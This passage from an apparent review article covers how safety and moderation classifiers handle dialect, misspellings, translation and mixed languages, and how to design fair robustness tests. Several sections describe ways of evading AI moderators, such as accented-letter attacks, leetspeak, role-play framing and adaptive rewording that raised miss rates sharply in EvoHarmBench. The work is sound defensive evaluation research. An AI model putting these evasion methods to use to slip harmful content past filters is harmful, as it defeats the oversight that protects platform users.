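The function *σ* maps a number to the range from 0 to 1, as the classifier's last step does. *θ* is the configuration's general safety, and *δ* is its adjustment for the language. *β* is the prompt's difficulty in English, *γ* is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and *τ* is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. *α* sets how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero.

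In another invented example, a configuration with *θ* = 3 is given a prompt with *β* = 1 and *α* = 1. In English, the chance of a safe answer is *σ*(2), or 88%. In a language where *γ* and *τ* are both 0.5, it falls to *σ*(1), or 73%. If the configuration is safer in that language, with *δ* = 1, the chance returns to 88%. A single failure rate would not distinguish a model that is weak in a language from a prompt that causes problems only in that language.

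Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, although it produced some extreme cases, as when "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". Native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had unusually high *τ* despite perfect translations. In 12 of them, they found an idea that was foreign to the culture or a request that sounded less threatening than in English. A prompt converted into dialect could have the same problem, so speakers of the dialect need to judge how serious the request sounds as well as whether its meaning has survived.

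Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each configuration, and the answers in low-resource languages were less consistent than those in English. A model that refuses a prompt may answer the same prompt on the next attempt. A test with one answer per prompt can therefore miss failures that a persistent user would find, and can make ordinary variation between answers look like an effect of dialect.

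## Retraining and text normalisation, and their side effects

If a filter handles unusual wording badly, its operator can standardise each text before filtering it or retrain the filter on more varied text. Either remedy can reduce errors but can also create new false alarms, sometimes for the dialect speakers it is meant to help.

### Standardising characters and spelling

Normalisation is a set of changes that a program makes to text before the tokenizer splits it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, describes a typical sequence. The program replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones, converts quotation marks and dashes to plain versions, strips accents, deletes invisible characters and collapses repeated spaces. These steps take almost no time, and a single one can make a large difference. For example, stripping accents protected BERT from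 Le and colleagues' attack with accented letters.

Stripping accents can also change the meaning of a harmless text. Without the tilde, the Spanish greeting "Feliz año nuevo" (happy new year) becomes "Feliz ano nuevo", which a filter might flag as sexual because "ano" means "anus". A grammar corrector could similarly change the meaning of AAE by turning "She be working", which describes a habit, into "She is working", which describes something happening now.

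A normaliser may also work badly on a language or type of error that its makers didn't have in mind. *An Unsupervised Normalization Algorithm for Noisy Text* (2021) tested searches through Bengali documents that contained scanning errors. In most cases, three existing normalisers gave worse search results than leaving the errors alone.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalising the training texts removed the altered examples that the detector could have learned from. It now trains on raw text and normalises only the texts the detector has to classify.

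### Translating before classifying

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) translates the whole text into English. The system first identifies the language, then sends English text straight to a safety model and anything else through a translation model first. If a prompt mixes languages, the system splits it and translates each part separately. The safety model then writes a short assessment and a verdict.

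X-Guard's developers tested it on 500 AI-written responses and their translations into 132 languages. Accuracy was 97.2% in English but 70.4% across the other languages, and they traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures. For seven languages, they also compared X-Guard with the larger version of Llama Guard 3, which reads the original text without translating it.

| Language | X-Guard, after translation | Llama Guard 3, original text |
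|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

Llama Guard scored 92.4% in English, so X-Guard had the better safety model, but X-Guard still did much worse in French. Translation helps most when the classifier handles the original language poorly, and it can make results worse when the classifier already handles that language well.

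The accuracy figures also count some bad translations as successes. In one example from Upadhayay and Behzadan, a question about burning down a local government office, written in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, became a passage about the Gaza Strip and damage to a building's foundations. The safety model still labelled it unsafe, but a different mistake could have removed the threat altogether. Upadhayay and Behzadan also acknowledge that translation limits the system's understanding of slang and culturally specific harm.

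X-Guard would probably not translate AAE, because a language detector would normally label it English. To use the same approach for dialect, an operator would need a program that converts dialect into SAE. In the back-translation check by Kim and colleagues, a language model did this well enough that OpenAI's filter rarely classified the converted prompt differently from the original SAE prompt.

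Conversion could therefore undo much of that filter's loss on dialect, but at best it would restore the SAE detection rate, which was only 30%. A language model had written the dialect prompts from SAE, and reversing that step is probably easier than converting what speakers write. Every model Kim and colleagues tried refused to convert the same 13 extreme prompts. An operator would need a rule for such cases, since the classifier would have no SAE text to classify.

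### Keeping the original beside the normalised text

Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, avoid discarding the original. Their filter screens prompts in Bangla, which people write in Bengali script, in Latin letters, mixed with English and in regional dialects. For each prompt *x*, the classifier receives five versions, or views:

*V*(*x*) = ⟨*x*, *u*(*x*), *h*(*u*(*x*)), *m*(*u*(*x*)), *n*(*u*(*x*))⟩

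Here *u* standardises characters and punctuation, *h* adds hints for common Bangla words in Latin letters, *m* marks the script of each part, and *n* replaces frequent informal spellings. Hassan and Hossain keep *x* so that people can later check what the user wrote. Keeping it also limits the damage from a bad replacement. A Spanish version of the filter would receive both "año" and "ano", and could use "año" to classify the greeting as harmless.

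The filter flagged 88.5% of the unsafe prompts in a test set of 354, compared with 55.2% for Qwen Guard and 41.7% for Nemotron. Its false alarm rate was 20.0%, between Qwen Guard's 13.3% and Nemotron's 35.6%. But it had trained on 1,664 prompts from the same collection, which gave it an advantage. Hassan and Hossain didn't test a version without the extra views, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from those views.

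The complete system blocks a prompt if the classifier labels it unsafe or is too uncertain, meaning that no label has a probability above 55%. The system refused 39% to 44% of harmless prompts, depending on the chat model behind it. That is about twice the classifier's own false alarm rate, so the uncertainty rule probably caused around half of these refusals.

The system refused harmless prompts most often when they were in dialect, rejecting 61% to 73% of them, compared with 33% to 40% of those in standard Bangla. No more than about 7% of harmful dialect prompts got through, so writing in dialect would have done little to help someone evade the system. However, the test had at most 28 harmless dialect prompts, and unlike the standard ones, they came from a hate speech dataset, so their subject matter may explain part of the difference.

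### Balancing the training data

Retraining changes the classifier rather than the text. Kim and colleagues tested how much dialect text retraining needs. They trained DistilBERT, the small language model underlying NSFW-T, on their own harmful and harmless prompts, keeping the total number of prompts fixed and varying the share in dialect. They put each prompt and its five dialect versions together in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier couldn't do well by remembering another version of a test prompt.

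The test prompts fall into 12 groups, one harmful and one harmless for each of the six varieties of English. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of these groups. The last column of the table shows how far, on average, the false alarm rates for the dialects were from the rate for SAE.

| SAE share of training prompts | Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | False alarm gap, in points |
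|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 95.0% | 68.2% | 11.5 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 97.7% | 84.6% | 5.2 |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 98.7% | 90.8% | 3.0 |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling and worst-group objective | 98.7% | 91.5% | 2.9 |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.95% | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| One-sixth | Ordinary | 100.0% | 99.95% | 0.0 |

With balanced sampling, each small batch of training examples draws equally from the 12 groups on average, so rare examples are repeated often. The worst-group objective gives extra weight to the groups on which the classifier performs badly. Balanced sampling accounts for 6.2 of the 6.9 points that the two methods gained together. But the worst-group results had a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points across ten training runs, so even the 6.2 points could be chance. The difference between training on SAE alone and training on balanced data is much too large to be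 chance.

When dialect text is very scarce, balanced sampling could lead the classifier to memorise the few dialect prompts instead of learning the dialects. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so at 99.5% SAE only about 21 were in dialect. These would fill five-sixths of an average batch, and the classifier would see each one roughly 165 times per pass through the data.

Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Detection rates were nearly identical in SAE and dialect even without dialect training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that balanced training would help a filter like OpenAI's, whose problem is missing harmful prompts in dialect.

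The near-perfect scores may also overstate what retraining can do. When 99% of the training prompts were in SAE, about 42 dialect prompts were enough to raise worst-group accuracy from 68% to 99.5%, which suggests that the task was easy. Kim and colleagues took the harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, and used GPT-5.4 to expand the harmless ones into lists of keywords with camera settings. A classifier could have learned to treat photographic jargon as a sign that a prompt was harmless. One Chicano English conversion replaced "indoor candid food portrait" with "inside the house", so conversion may have caused the false alarms by removing that jargon. A few dialect examples might correct this error, but messages written by real speakers would be a harder test.

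### Dialect training for disinformation detectors

Lucas and colleagues compared training on SAE alone with training on dialect alone and on both together. They tested ten disinformation detectors on claims in all 50 of their dialects. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of the detectors and a calculated average for all ten.

| Detector | Trained on SAE | Trained on dialect | Trained on both |
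|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.3 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| BERT | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 83.3 | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| BiGRU, an older design | 96.1 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| dEFEND, an older design | 94.8 | 88.6 | 87.5 |
| Average of all ten | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.0 |

Dialect training raised RoBERTa's score by almost 10 points, but it made no difference on average across the ten detectors, because the older designs lost about as much as RoBERTa and a few others gained. A platform can't assume that retraining will help one model just because it helped another.

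Retraining also changed which errors the detectors made. The false alarm rate, the share of true claims labelled fake, rose by an average of 4.7 points after training on dialect alone and 11.3 points after training on both dialect and SAE. Lucas and colleagues attribute the larger rise to dEFEND, whose false alarm rate went up by 43.5 points. If 11.3 is a simple average over the ten detectors, the other nine still rose by an average of about 7.7 points. RoBERTa's main error was false alarms after training on dialect alone, but misses after training on both.

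Lucas and colleagues recommend leaving SAE out of the training data. They suggest that too much of it pulls a detector back towards standard patterns, but they haven't tested this explanation. They also report scores only for dialect claims, so a platform that receives both dialect and SAE would need to check that a detector trained without SAE still works on SAE.

Detectors may not need training text in every dialect, but this depends heavily on the model. When Lucas and colleagues trained mDeBERTa, a small multilingual model, on one dialect at a time, its F1 score on the other 49 averaged 97.2. XLM-RoBERTa averaged only 39.8 in the same test. One program generated all 50 dialects from a shared set of rules, which probably makes it easier for a detector to generalise across them than it would be in text written by real speakers.

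### Predicting dialect as a second task

A classifier might confuse dialect with abuse less often if it learned to recognise each separately. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth, 2024) tested this on about 45,000 online posts. All the tasks shared one language model, but each had its own final layer. Training alternated between the tasks, so the shared model had to learn features useful for all of them.

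One task was to predict whether a post was offensive, and another was to predict whether it was in AAE. Some versions also learned to predict whether any offence was intentional, whether the post was lewd, whether it targeted a group, and whether its author belonged to that group.

| Tasks learned | False alarms, AAE | False alarms, other posts | Detection rate, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 37.2% | 19.0% | 91.8% |
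| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% | 93.8% |
| Offensiveness and four related judgements | 33.1% | 18.1% | 93.4% |
| All six | 35.3% | 18.9% | 93.5% |

Adding the dialect task reduced false alarms on AAE by 1.8 points and also improved detection. Adding the four related judgements reduced false alarms by 4.1 points, but including the dialect task with them undid about half of that reduction. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that the related judgements may help the model recognise harmless uses of words that are often offensive. Even the best version gave false alarms on AAE nearly twice as often as on other posts.

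The AAE labels came from an automatic classifier that found only 74% of the AAE posts in a balanced test, so better labels might make the dialect task more useful. The offensiveness labels are a more basic limit because they came from human judgments. If people wrongly marked harmless AAE as offensive, a model can learn to tell dialect and offensiveness apart and still reproduce their mistakes.

### Training on known evasions

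To train a classifier against deliberate changes, developers alter some training texts in ways evaders are known to use, keep the original labels, and train on both versions. This works well against the kinds of changes included in training. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) reports that Perspective now gives high toxicity scores to the phrases that fooled it in 2017. Such training helps less against a search that can adapt, as Tan and colleagues found with SpanBERT.

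*ContiGuard* (2026) reports that toxicity classifiers trained on a fixed set of changes to text struggle as people invent more. The paper collected nine kinds of change and updated its classifier as each one appeared. This can shorten how long a new evasion works, but someone still has to notice the evasion and label examples before the classifier can learn from them.

The training set also needs harmless altered texts. If every misspelt example is abusive, the classifier can learn to treat misspelling itself as a sign of abuse, as it can with dialect words. It would then wrongly flag more texts by people who make typing errors or write in dialect.

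A test without harmless texts can hide this problem, as happened with a Polish safety classifier described in *Baszta* (2026). Its developers added 340 invented requests about crime, in the style of known attacks, to the training data. On a set of 520 attack prompts, the F1 score for crime rose from 0.675 to 0.985. But 505 of those prompts were about crime, so a program that labelled every prompt as crime would also have scored 0.985.

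The developers did find some evidence of a real benefit on a different set of prompts, more than half of them harmless. Their classifier's F1 score was 1.9 points lower on requests placed inside a role-play or fictional scenario than on plain requests. The drop was 8.7 points for an older Polish classifier without this training, though the difference between the two drops was borderline statistically significant.

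They had also set the final version's thresholds using the attack prompts, and at those thresholds it flagged every safe text as crime. When they reset the thresholds using a collection that included many safe texts, the false alarm rate fell to 5.5%, but the average F1 score on the attack prompts dropped from 0.70 to 0.50.

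## What a robustness test should cover

The Polish classifier scored well on prompts that were nearly all about crime, but at the same thresholds it labelled every safe text as crime. To catch such failures, an operator needs a test with many more kinds of text. A good way to start is to list what the classifier should be able to do.

### Testing one ability at a time

Developers usually test a classifier on posts they held back from its training data. If the annotators mislabelled harmless AAE as offensive, the held-back posts contain the same mistakes, and a classifier that has learned them gets a high score. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) proposed testing each ability separately, with texts written for the purpose.

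HateCheck tests 29 abilities of hate speech detection models. The researchers chose them from 59 candidates, which came from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work against online hate. They kept only abilities for which they could write short texts with an undisputed label, which ruled out humour. Eighteen of the tests use hateful texts, such as threats, questions and misspelt insults. The other eleven use harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Most texts came from templates with a slot for one of seven groups. Five annotators labelled each text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers discarded the text and all others from its template. This left 3,728 texts.

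The table shows how two commercial classifiers did around the end of 2020. SiftNinja was a filter from a company called Two Hat.

| Texts | Perspective, correct | SiftNinja, correct |
|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless texts | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Harmless: a hateful statement negated | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Harmless: hate quoted in order to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% |

A test needs both harmful and harmless texts for every ability, because Perspective would look excellent on the hateful texts alone and SiftNinja on the harmless ones alone. SiftNinja passed nearly all the negated statements because it flagged very little of anything.

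Developers can also use separate scores to see what to repair. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), the language model Llama-3 misjudged 6% of hateful texts with digits in place of letters, but 94% of texts that quoted hate to condemn it. Llama-3 would therefore gain little from more training on altered spellings.

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score shows only the absence of one weakness. Their texts are all in English, and *Lost in Moderation* points out that they don't cover dialects. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages and adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin script. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adds Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. It builds on SGHateCheck, a version for Singapore that includes Singlish, so at least one English dialect has such tests. SGHateCheck's templates derive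 from HateCheck's, so a tester could probably match many of the Singlish texts with their English originals.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, applied the same idea to other harms, including fraud, bullying and gambling. Tuzhykov tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial message-screening service, on 2,332 texts in English, Ukrainian and mixed varieties. The service's vendor had hired the company that paid for the study, though Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control.

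### A grid of changes and harms

A tester can cover more than hate speech by combining each kind of change with each kind of harm that the operator's rules forbid. Each combination needs both harmful and harmless texts with the same change. The table gives one example of each.

| Kind of change | Harmful text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and spacing | An insult with altered characters | A birthday greeting with altered characters |
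| Spelling | A misspelt threat | A misspelt question about homework |
| Word choice | A threat without violent words | A film review full of violent words |
| Coded terms | A term in its hostile sense | The same term in its ordinary sense |
| Grammar | A threat with a learner's errors | A job application with a learner's errors |
| Dialect | Harassment in AAE | Friendly teasing in AAE |
| Mixed languages | A scam that switches between languages | A family chat that does the same |

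The grid separates kinds of harm because a classifier may handle them very differently. In *BELLS-O* (2026), OpenAI's moderation model caught between 38% and 95% of harmful chatbot exchanges, depending on the category. Dialect could also affect one category much more than the others, as it did with Qwen 3.8's answers about intellectual property in Arabic. A tester can leave out combinations that nobody uses.

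Mixed languages need their own row because many people switch languages within a conversation. Ng and colleagues call this a common way of evading moderation in Southeast Asia, but leave tests of it to future work. Tuzhykov tested Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service caught 98% of the harmful Surzhyk texts, compared with 89% of the English ones. There were fewer than 50 harmful Surzhyk texts, so the true rate could be as low as 89%, but nothing suggests that mixing the languages helped them evade moderation.

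The writer's role also affects detection. The same service caught 95% of messages from people doing harm but only 64% of reports from bystanders, though Tuzhykov didn't test the service's settings for such reports. If the dialect half of a test contained more bystander reports than the SAE half, its detection rate would be lower even if dialect had no effect. Matched pairs avoid this problem because both texts have the same message and the same kind of speaker.

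### Versions of each message

Each message needs several versions, not just one in SAE and one in dialect, because a verdict can change for reasons unrelated to dialect. The tester compares the verdict on each version with the first verdict on the SAE original.

| Version | What a different verdict may reflect |
|---|---|
| The same SAE text, submitted again | Random variation between runs |
| An SAE paraphrase | Rewording of any kind |
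| The SAE text with typing errors | Unfamiliar spelling |
| The dialect version | Any of these, or the dialect itself |

A robustness test should submit each text more than once. Tuzhykov sent every text to the service three times, and 3.2% of the verdicts changed at least once. Between the second and third runs, 18 harmful texts lost their flags and 22 gained one. A tester who ran each version only once could mistake these changes for effects of dialect.

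A dialect test should also include typing errors that change the original text about as much as the dialect does, as in the test by Kim and colleagues. Without this control, a tester could blame dialect for misses that any unfamiliar spelling would cause.

For a chat model, the tester also needs a control prompt that differs from the dialect prompt only in dialect. In the experiment by Haq and Saldías, the AAE instruction opened with "Yo" and mentioned needing help, but the control did neither, so the friendlier tone or the extra request could have changed the reply. A fairer control would ask for help in casual SAE.

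Automatic quality checks can remove a message in one dialect but keep it in another. Lucas and colleagues kept 99.5% of their Hong Kong English conversions but only 71.4% of their Chicano English ones. The remaining texts therefore carry partly different messages, so a difference in detection could come from the messages rather than the dialect. Kim and colleagues kept only the messages that exist in every dialect, which makes the set smaller but the comparison fair.

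### Speakers as writers and judges

Haq and Saldías acknowledge that native speakers would be the best source of natural dialect, but they didn't use any, partly because people writing freely might vary the phrasing and make some prompts harder than others. The concern is fair, but a tester can limit the variation by giving speakers a fixed message to rewrite and having other speakers check the result, as was done for ReDial. Such a check can also catch errors. The AAE instruction in Haq and Saldías's experiment contains "hit with a me a quick lil'", which looks like an editing mistake rather than a feature of AAE.

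Text from language models needs even more checking. Ng and colleagues had native speakers rate test texts made from templates that people had translated or corrected, and test texts that a language model wrote from examples. Of the model's texts, 72% met every quality standard, compared with either 83% or 89% of the template texts, since the paper gives both figures.

The model's texts also often failed to test the intended ability. Speakers rated how well the texts did this on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.47 in Indonesian and 0.44 in Singlish. If a model is supposed to write negated hate but writes a plain compliment instead, the classifier's negation score is a poor measure of how well it handles negation.

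A classifier's results can also depend on which language model wrote the test texts. The service in Tuzhykov's study caught 94% of harmful texts by Claude, 89% of those by Gemini and 68% of those by Qwen, though the Qwen figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 28 harmful texts. Even so, a tester who uses generated text should take it from several models and include some text written by people, which Tuzhykov planned but had no time to do.

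Dialect speakers should also label the dialect versions. Faisal and colleagues compared language models' ratings with human labels for the English originals. If a translation made a sentence milder, a model could have been right to rate it lower, but the comparison would still have counted that as an error.

Language models are poor substitutes for these human labels, because a model used as a judge may share the classifier's bias. If both tend to label AAE as hostile, the test will count the classifier's false alarms as correct flags. A model can still pick out texts for people to check. In Tuzhykov's study, GPT-5.4 mini labeled 38 of 71 supposedly harmless texts by Gemini as still containing the harmful element. Tuzhykov then sharpened the instructions and had those texts regenerated. If they had stayed in, the test would have counted the service's correct flags on them as false alarms.

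### Average error and worst case

The operator needs to know the average error rate on natural writing and the worst-case error rate against someone who keeps trying to evade moderation. To measure the average, the tester needs sample messages that contain dialect features and spelling errors about as often as people use them. To measure the worst case, the tester may reword a message repeatedly and adapt to each verdict.

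Moderators can miss far more harmful posts after adaptive rewording than before it. In *EvoHarmBench*, seven leading language models missed an average of 38.4% of harmful posts in their original wording and 80.3% after twelve rounds of adaptive rewording. All the posts had already escaped a platform's filter, so 38.4% isn't the average for ordinary harmful posts. The test included no harmless posts, so a moderator that flagged everything would have got a perfect score.

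A worst-case figure means little unless readers know how many attempts the tester had, what the tester saw after each one, and which tools the tester used. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the evasion success rate was 73.0% when a DeepSeek model did the rewording, 39.9% with a Qwen model and 12.3% with GPT-5.5, which mostly refused or returned harmless versions. Gemini would have looked robust to a tester who used only GPT-5.5. Testers should set these limits before starting and publish them with the result.

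People also need to check the rewordings that pass moderation. *EvoHarmBench* automatically scored whether each rewording still conveyed the harm. In a sample that had passed moderation, people agreed with 84% of the "still harmful" scores, but they also thought 77% of the lower-scoring rewordings were still harmful. These results don't establish the paper's claim that its success rate is a lower bound. If the same shares held for the seven leading models, the true rate would be between about 67%, if no lower-scoring rewordings passed moderation, and 83%, if all of them did.

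### How many texts a test needs

Suppose a filter flags 30% of harmful texts in SAE, as OpenAI's did in Kim and colleagues' test, and 27% in a dialect. If the tester uses different messages for the two groups, with *n* texts in each, the standard error of the difference is approximately

SE = √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the detection rate. With *p* = 0.30, this gives 4.6 percentage points for 200 texts per group and 1.4 points for 2,216, the number of harmful prompts that Kim and colleagues used. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

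The smaller test therefore can't reliably detect a real 3-point drop. The drop is less than one standard error, and about a quarter of the time the dialect would appear to have the higher detection rate. The larger test would find a significant drop only about 59% of the time. For an 80% chance of finding one, the tester would need roughly 3,500 texts in each group.

Matched pairs reduce the number considerably. Much of the noise in an unpaired test comes from the messages, because one group may happen to contain more blatant threats. In a paired test, a blatant threat appears in both versions, gets two flags and has no effect on the difference. Only pairs with different verdicts matter. If *b* is the share of pairs where only the SAE version gets a flag, and *c* is the share where only the dialect version does, the drop is *b* − *c* and its standard error is

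SE = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*)

Suppose *b* is 6% and *c* is 3%, which gives the same 3-point drop.

| Design | Standard error, in points | 3-point drop, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate texts per group | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| 200 matched pairs | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 2,216 separate texts per group | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 2,216 matched pairs | 0.6 | 4.7 |

About 780 pairs would give an 80% chance of finding the drop, compared with 3,500 texts per group without pairing. The gain depends on how often the two verdicts in a pair agree. If they were unrelated, about 41% of pairs would get different verdicts and pairing would not reduce the number of texts needed.

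Kim and colleagues and Tuzhykov both used McNemar's test to check whether chance could easily explain the split between *b* and *c*. Of Tuzhykov's 238 pairs of English texts and their Ukrainian translations, the service was right only in English in 4 and only in Ukrainian in 7. If neither language had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur 55% of the time, so the result gives no sign of a difference. Testers should publish both counts as well as the net drop.

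These formulas assume that the messages are independent. HateCheck's templates produce the same sentence about seven different groups, and a classifier that misses one version will probably miss others. The tester should therefore base the sample size on the number of distinct messages, not the number of texts.

### What to report

The main result should be a table of misses and false alarms for each dialect at the threshold the operator uses. Some common measures don't take the threshold into account. In English, Tuteliq Detect's risk score separated harmful from harmless gambling texts perfectly, but the service still recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones because its rule for acting on the score was flawed. *Lost in Moderation* therefore recommends that companies selling moderation services give better guidance on setting thresholds.

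A robustness test should measure both false alarms and missed violations, because a low rate of one does not guarantee a low rate of the other. *Safety-Flag* (2026) describes a language model that raised few false alarms but passed a statement calling for disabled children to be kept out of public schools. Artificial Analysis recommends reporting both kinds of error along with delay and cost, but its own comparison of guard models has no figures by dialect.

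Every rate needs a confidence interval, especially when it looks perfect. Tuteliq Detect flagged none of the harmless English texts about romance scams, but there were fewer than 120 of them, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of messages were harmful, only about one flag in five might be correct. Detection rates are uncertain too. In *BELLS-O*, Llama Guard 4 caught 50% of the 100 harmful exchanges in one category, with a confidence interval of 40% to 60%.

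A robustness test should report the worst group's result alongside the average, because a high average can hide a poor result for one group, as it did when Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on SAE alone. But when there are many groups, the worst can look bad by chance. Suppose a classifier catches exactly 30% of harmful texts in each of 50 dialects, and the tester uses a separate sample of 200 harmful texts for each dialect. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 23%. The tester should therefore repeat the test on new texts before reporting a problem with the lowest-scoring dialect.

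### Keeping the test current

Coded terms go out of date fastest. Testers should regularly ask people who know the relevant communities for new terms and new meanings of old ones. Keeping some old terms in the test also makes sense, because a retrained classifier may no longer detect them.

Retraining can unintentionally damage a model's existing abilities. Ng and colleagues gave Google's Gemma model extra training on hate speech from social media. Its F1 score rose from 74 to 86 in Singlish but fell from 77 to 65 in Mandarin, a drop that a test of Singlish alone would have missed. They suggest that the Mandarin score fell because the training data had too few of the altered spellings that appear in the Mandarin tests.

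The operator should repeat the test after any update or change of threshold, and record the version with each result. Changing the software around a model can affect detection as much as changing the model. During Tuzhykov's study, the vendor released a new version of the service with the same model but different software for handling requests. Tuzhykov sent 443 identical texts before and after the change, and detection rose from 90.0% to 97.3%.

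Prepared texts can't show everything a classifier misses on a live platform, so the operator should also have people read a random sample of posts the classifier didn't flag. User reports can't replace this review, because members of a closed group rarely report each other.

Such a sample has to be large. If 10 posts in 1,000 are harmful, the imaginary classifier with a 70% detection rate misses 3 of them, so about 0.3% of the unflagged posts are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain about three harmful ones, which is compatible with a true share of 0.1% to 0.9%. The operator could conclude only that the detection rate is between 45% and 88%. Reading more posts with scores just below the threshold finds misses faster, but the operator must then give those posts less weight when estimating the overall rate. The sample still needs some posts with low scores, because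 the classifier may give a harmful post a score far below the threshold.

### Cost

Combining each of seven kinds of change with each of eight kinds of harm, in both harmful and harmless texts, gives 112 cells. With 100 texts per cell, the test has 11,200 in total. *Lost in Moderation* lists Microsoft's moderation service at $0.40 per 1,000 calls, so running the whole set once at that price would cost less than $5.

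People's time costs far more. Röttger and colleagues paid annotators £16 an hour. If three people label every text and each label takes a minute, labelling takes 560 hours and costs about £9,000 at that rate. Writing the texts would add to the cost, although programs can make most of the character and spelling changes.

With 100 texts, a cell can reveal only large failures. Making every cell big enough to detect a 3-point drop would take several times as many texts. A tester can use fewer by looking for large failures in small cells and spreading about 780 harmful pairs per dialect over all the kinds of harm to measure each dialect's average effect. The tester can then add texts wherever a cell looks bad. Harmless texts need a similar calculation, based on the false alarm rate the operator can tolerate.

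### Publishing the test

Publishing a test lets others check the results and run it on other classifiers, but it also shows evaders what gets through. Kim and colleagues published all their prompts. They argue that because the failures affect whole communities, disclosure does more good than silence. Tuzhykov shares the texts on request and puts a marker string in each file so that people can later detect whether a developer trained a model on them. *EvoHarmBench* promises the full data in its abstract, but only the software, under controlled access, in its ethics statement.

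Some test materials are riskier to publish than others. The finding that OpenAI's filter catches slightly less in AAE is of little use to an evader. Rewordings that a program has optimised against a classifier are much more dangerous. In *EvoHarmBench*, about half of such rewordings still worked on moderators that the program hadn't targeted. It is therefore reasonable to publish the design, the harmless texts and the error rates, and to share successful rewordings only with the vendor and vetted researchers.

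Keeping some texts private also protects the test. HateCheck's texts are public, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and raise their scores without improving on other texts. New, private texts that test the same abilities would show whether higher scores reflect real improvement.

### Whether dialect tests treat speakers as suspects

A test of whether dialect gets harmful messages past a filter could suggest that dialect speakers have something to hide. Calling dialect a "natural adversarial perturbation" encourages this impression, since it puts everyday speech in the same category as an attack. An operator who learns that the classifier misses more threats in AAE might also lower the threshold for posts that look like AAE, and so flag more harmless posts by the same people.

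Not testing on dialect would leave its speakers worse off, because they would still face false alarms that nobody measured. Harmful texts that the filter misses can hurt them too, since people who write in a dialect often write to others who speak it. The target of a threat written in African American English may well speak it too. A test with as many harmless texts as harmful ones measures both problems. It would also show the damage from a lower threshold before the operator introduced it.

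The objection does give good reasons to be careful with people's writing. Paid volunteers can write the dialect texts, so the tester doesn't have to search for real users who seem to belong to a group. The volunteers should know in advance that some of the work involves abusive messages, and be free to refuse it. Speakers of the dialect should also see the results before publication, because they may notice that a supposed threat is a common joke.

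Live samples are harder to handle because measuring the error rate for a dialect requires labeling posts by dialect, which can amount to guessing the writer's ethnicity. Reviewers can label the posts without seeing the writer's name or account. The operator needs only the totals for each dialect, so it can delete the labels on individual posts after counting the errors.
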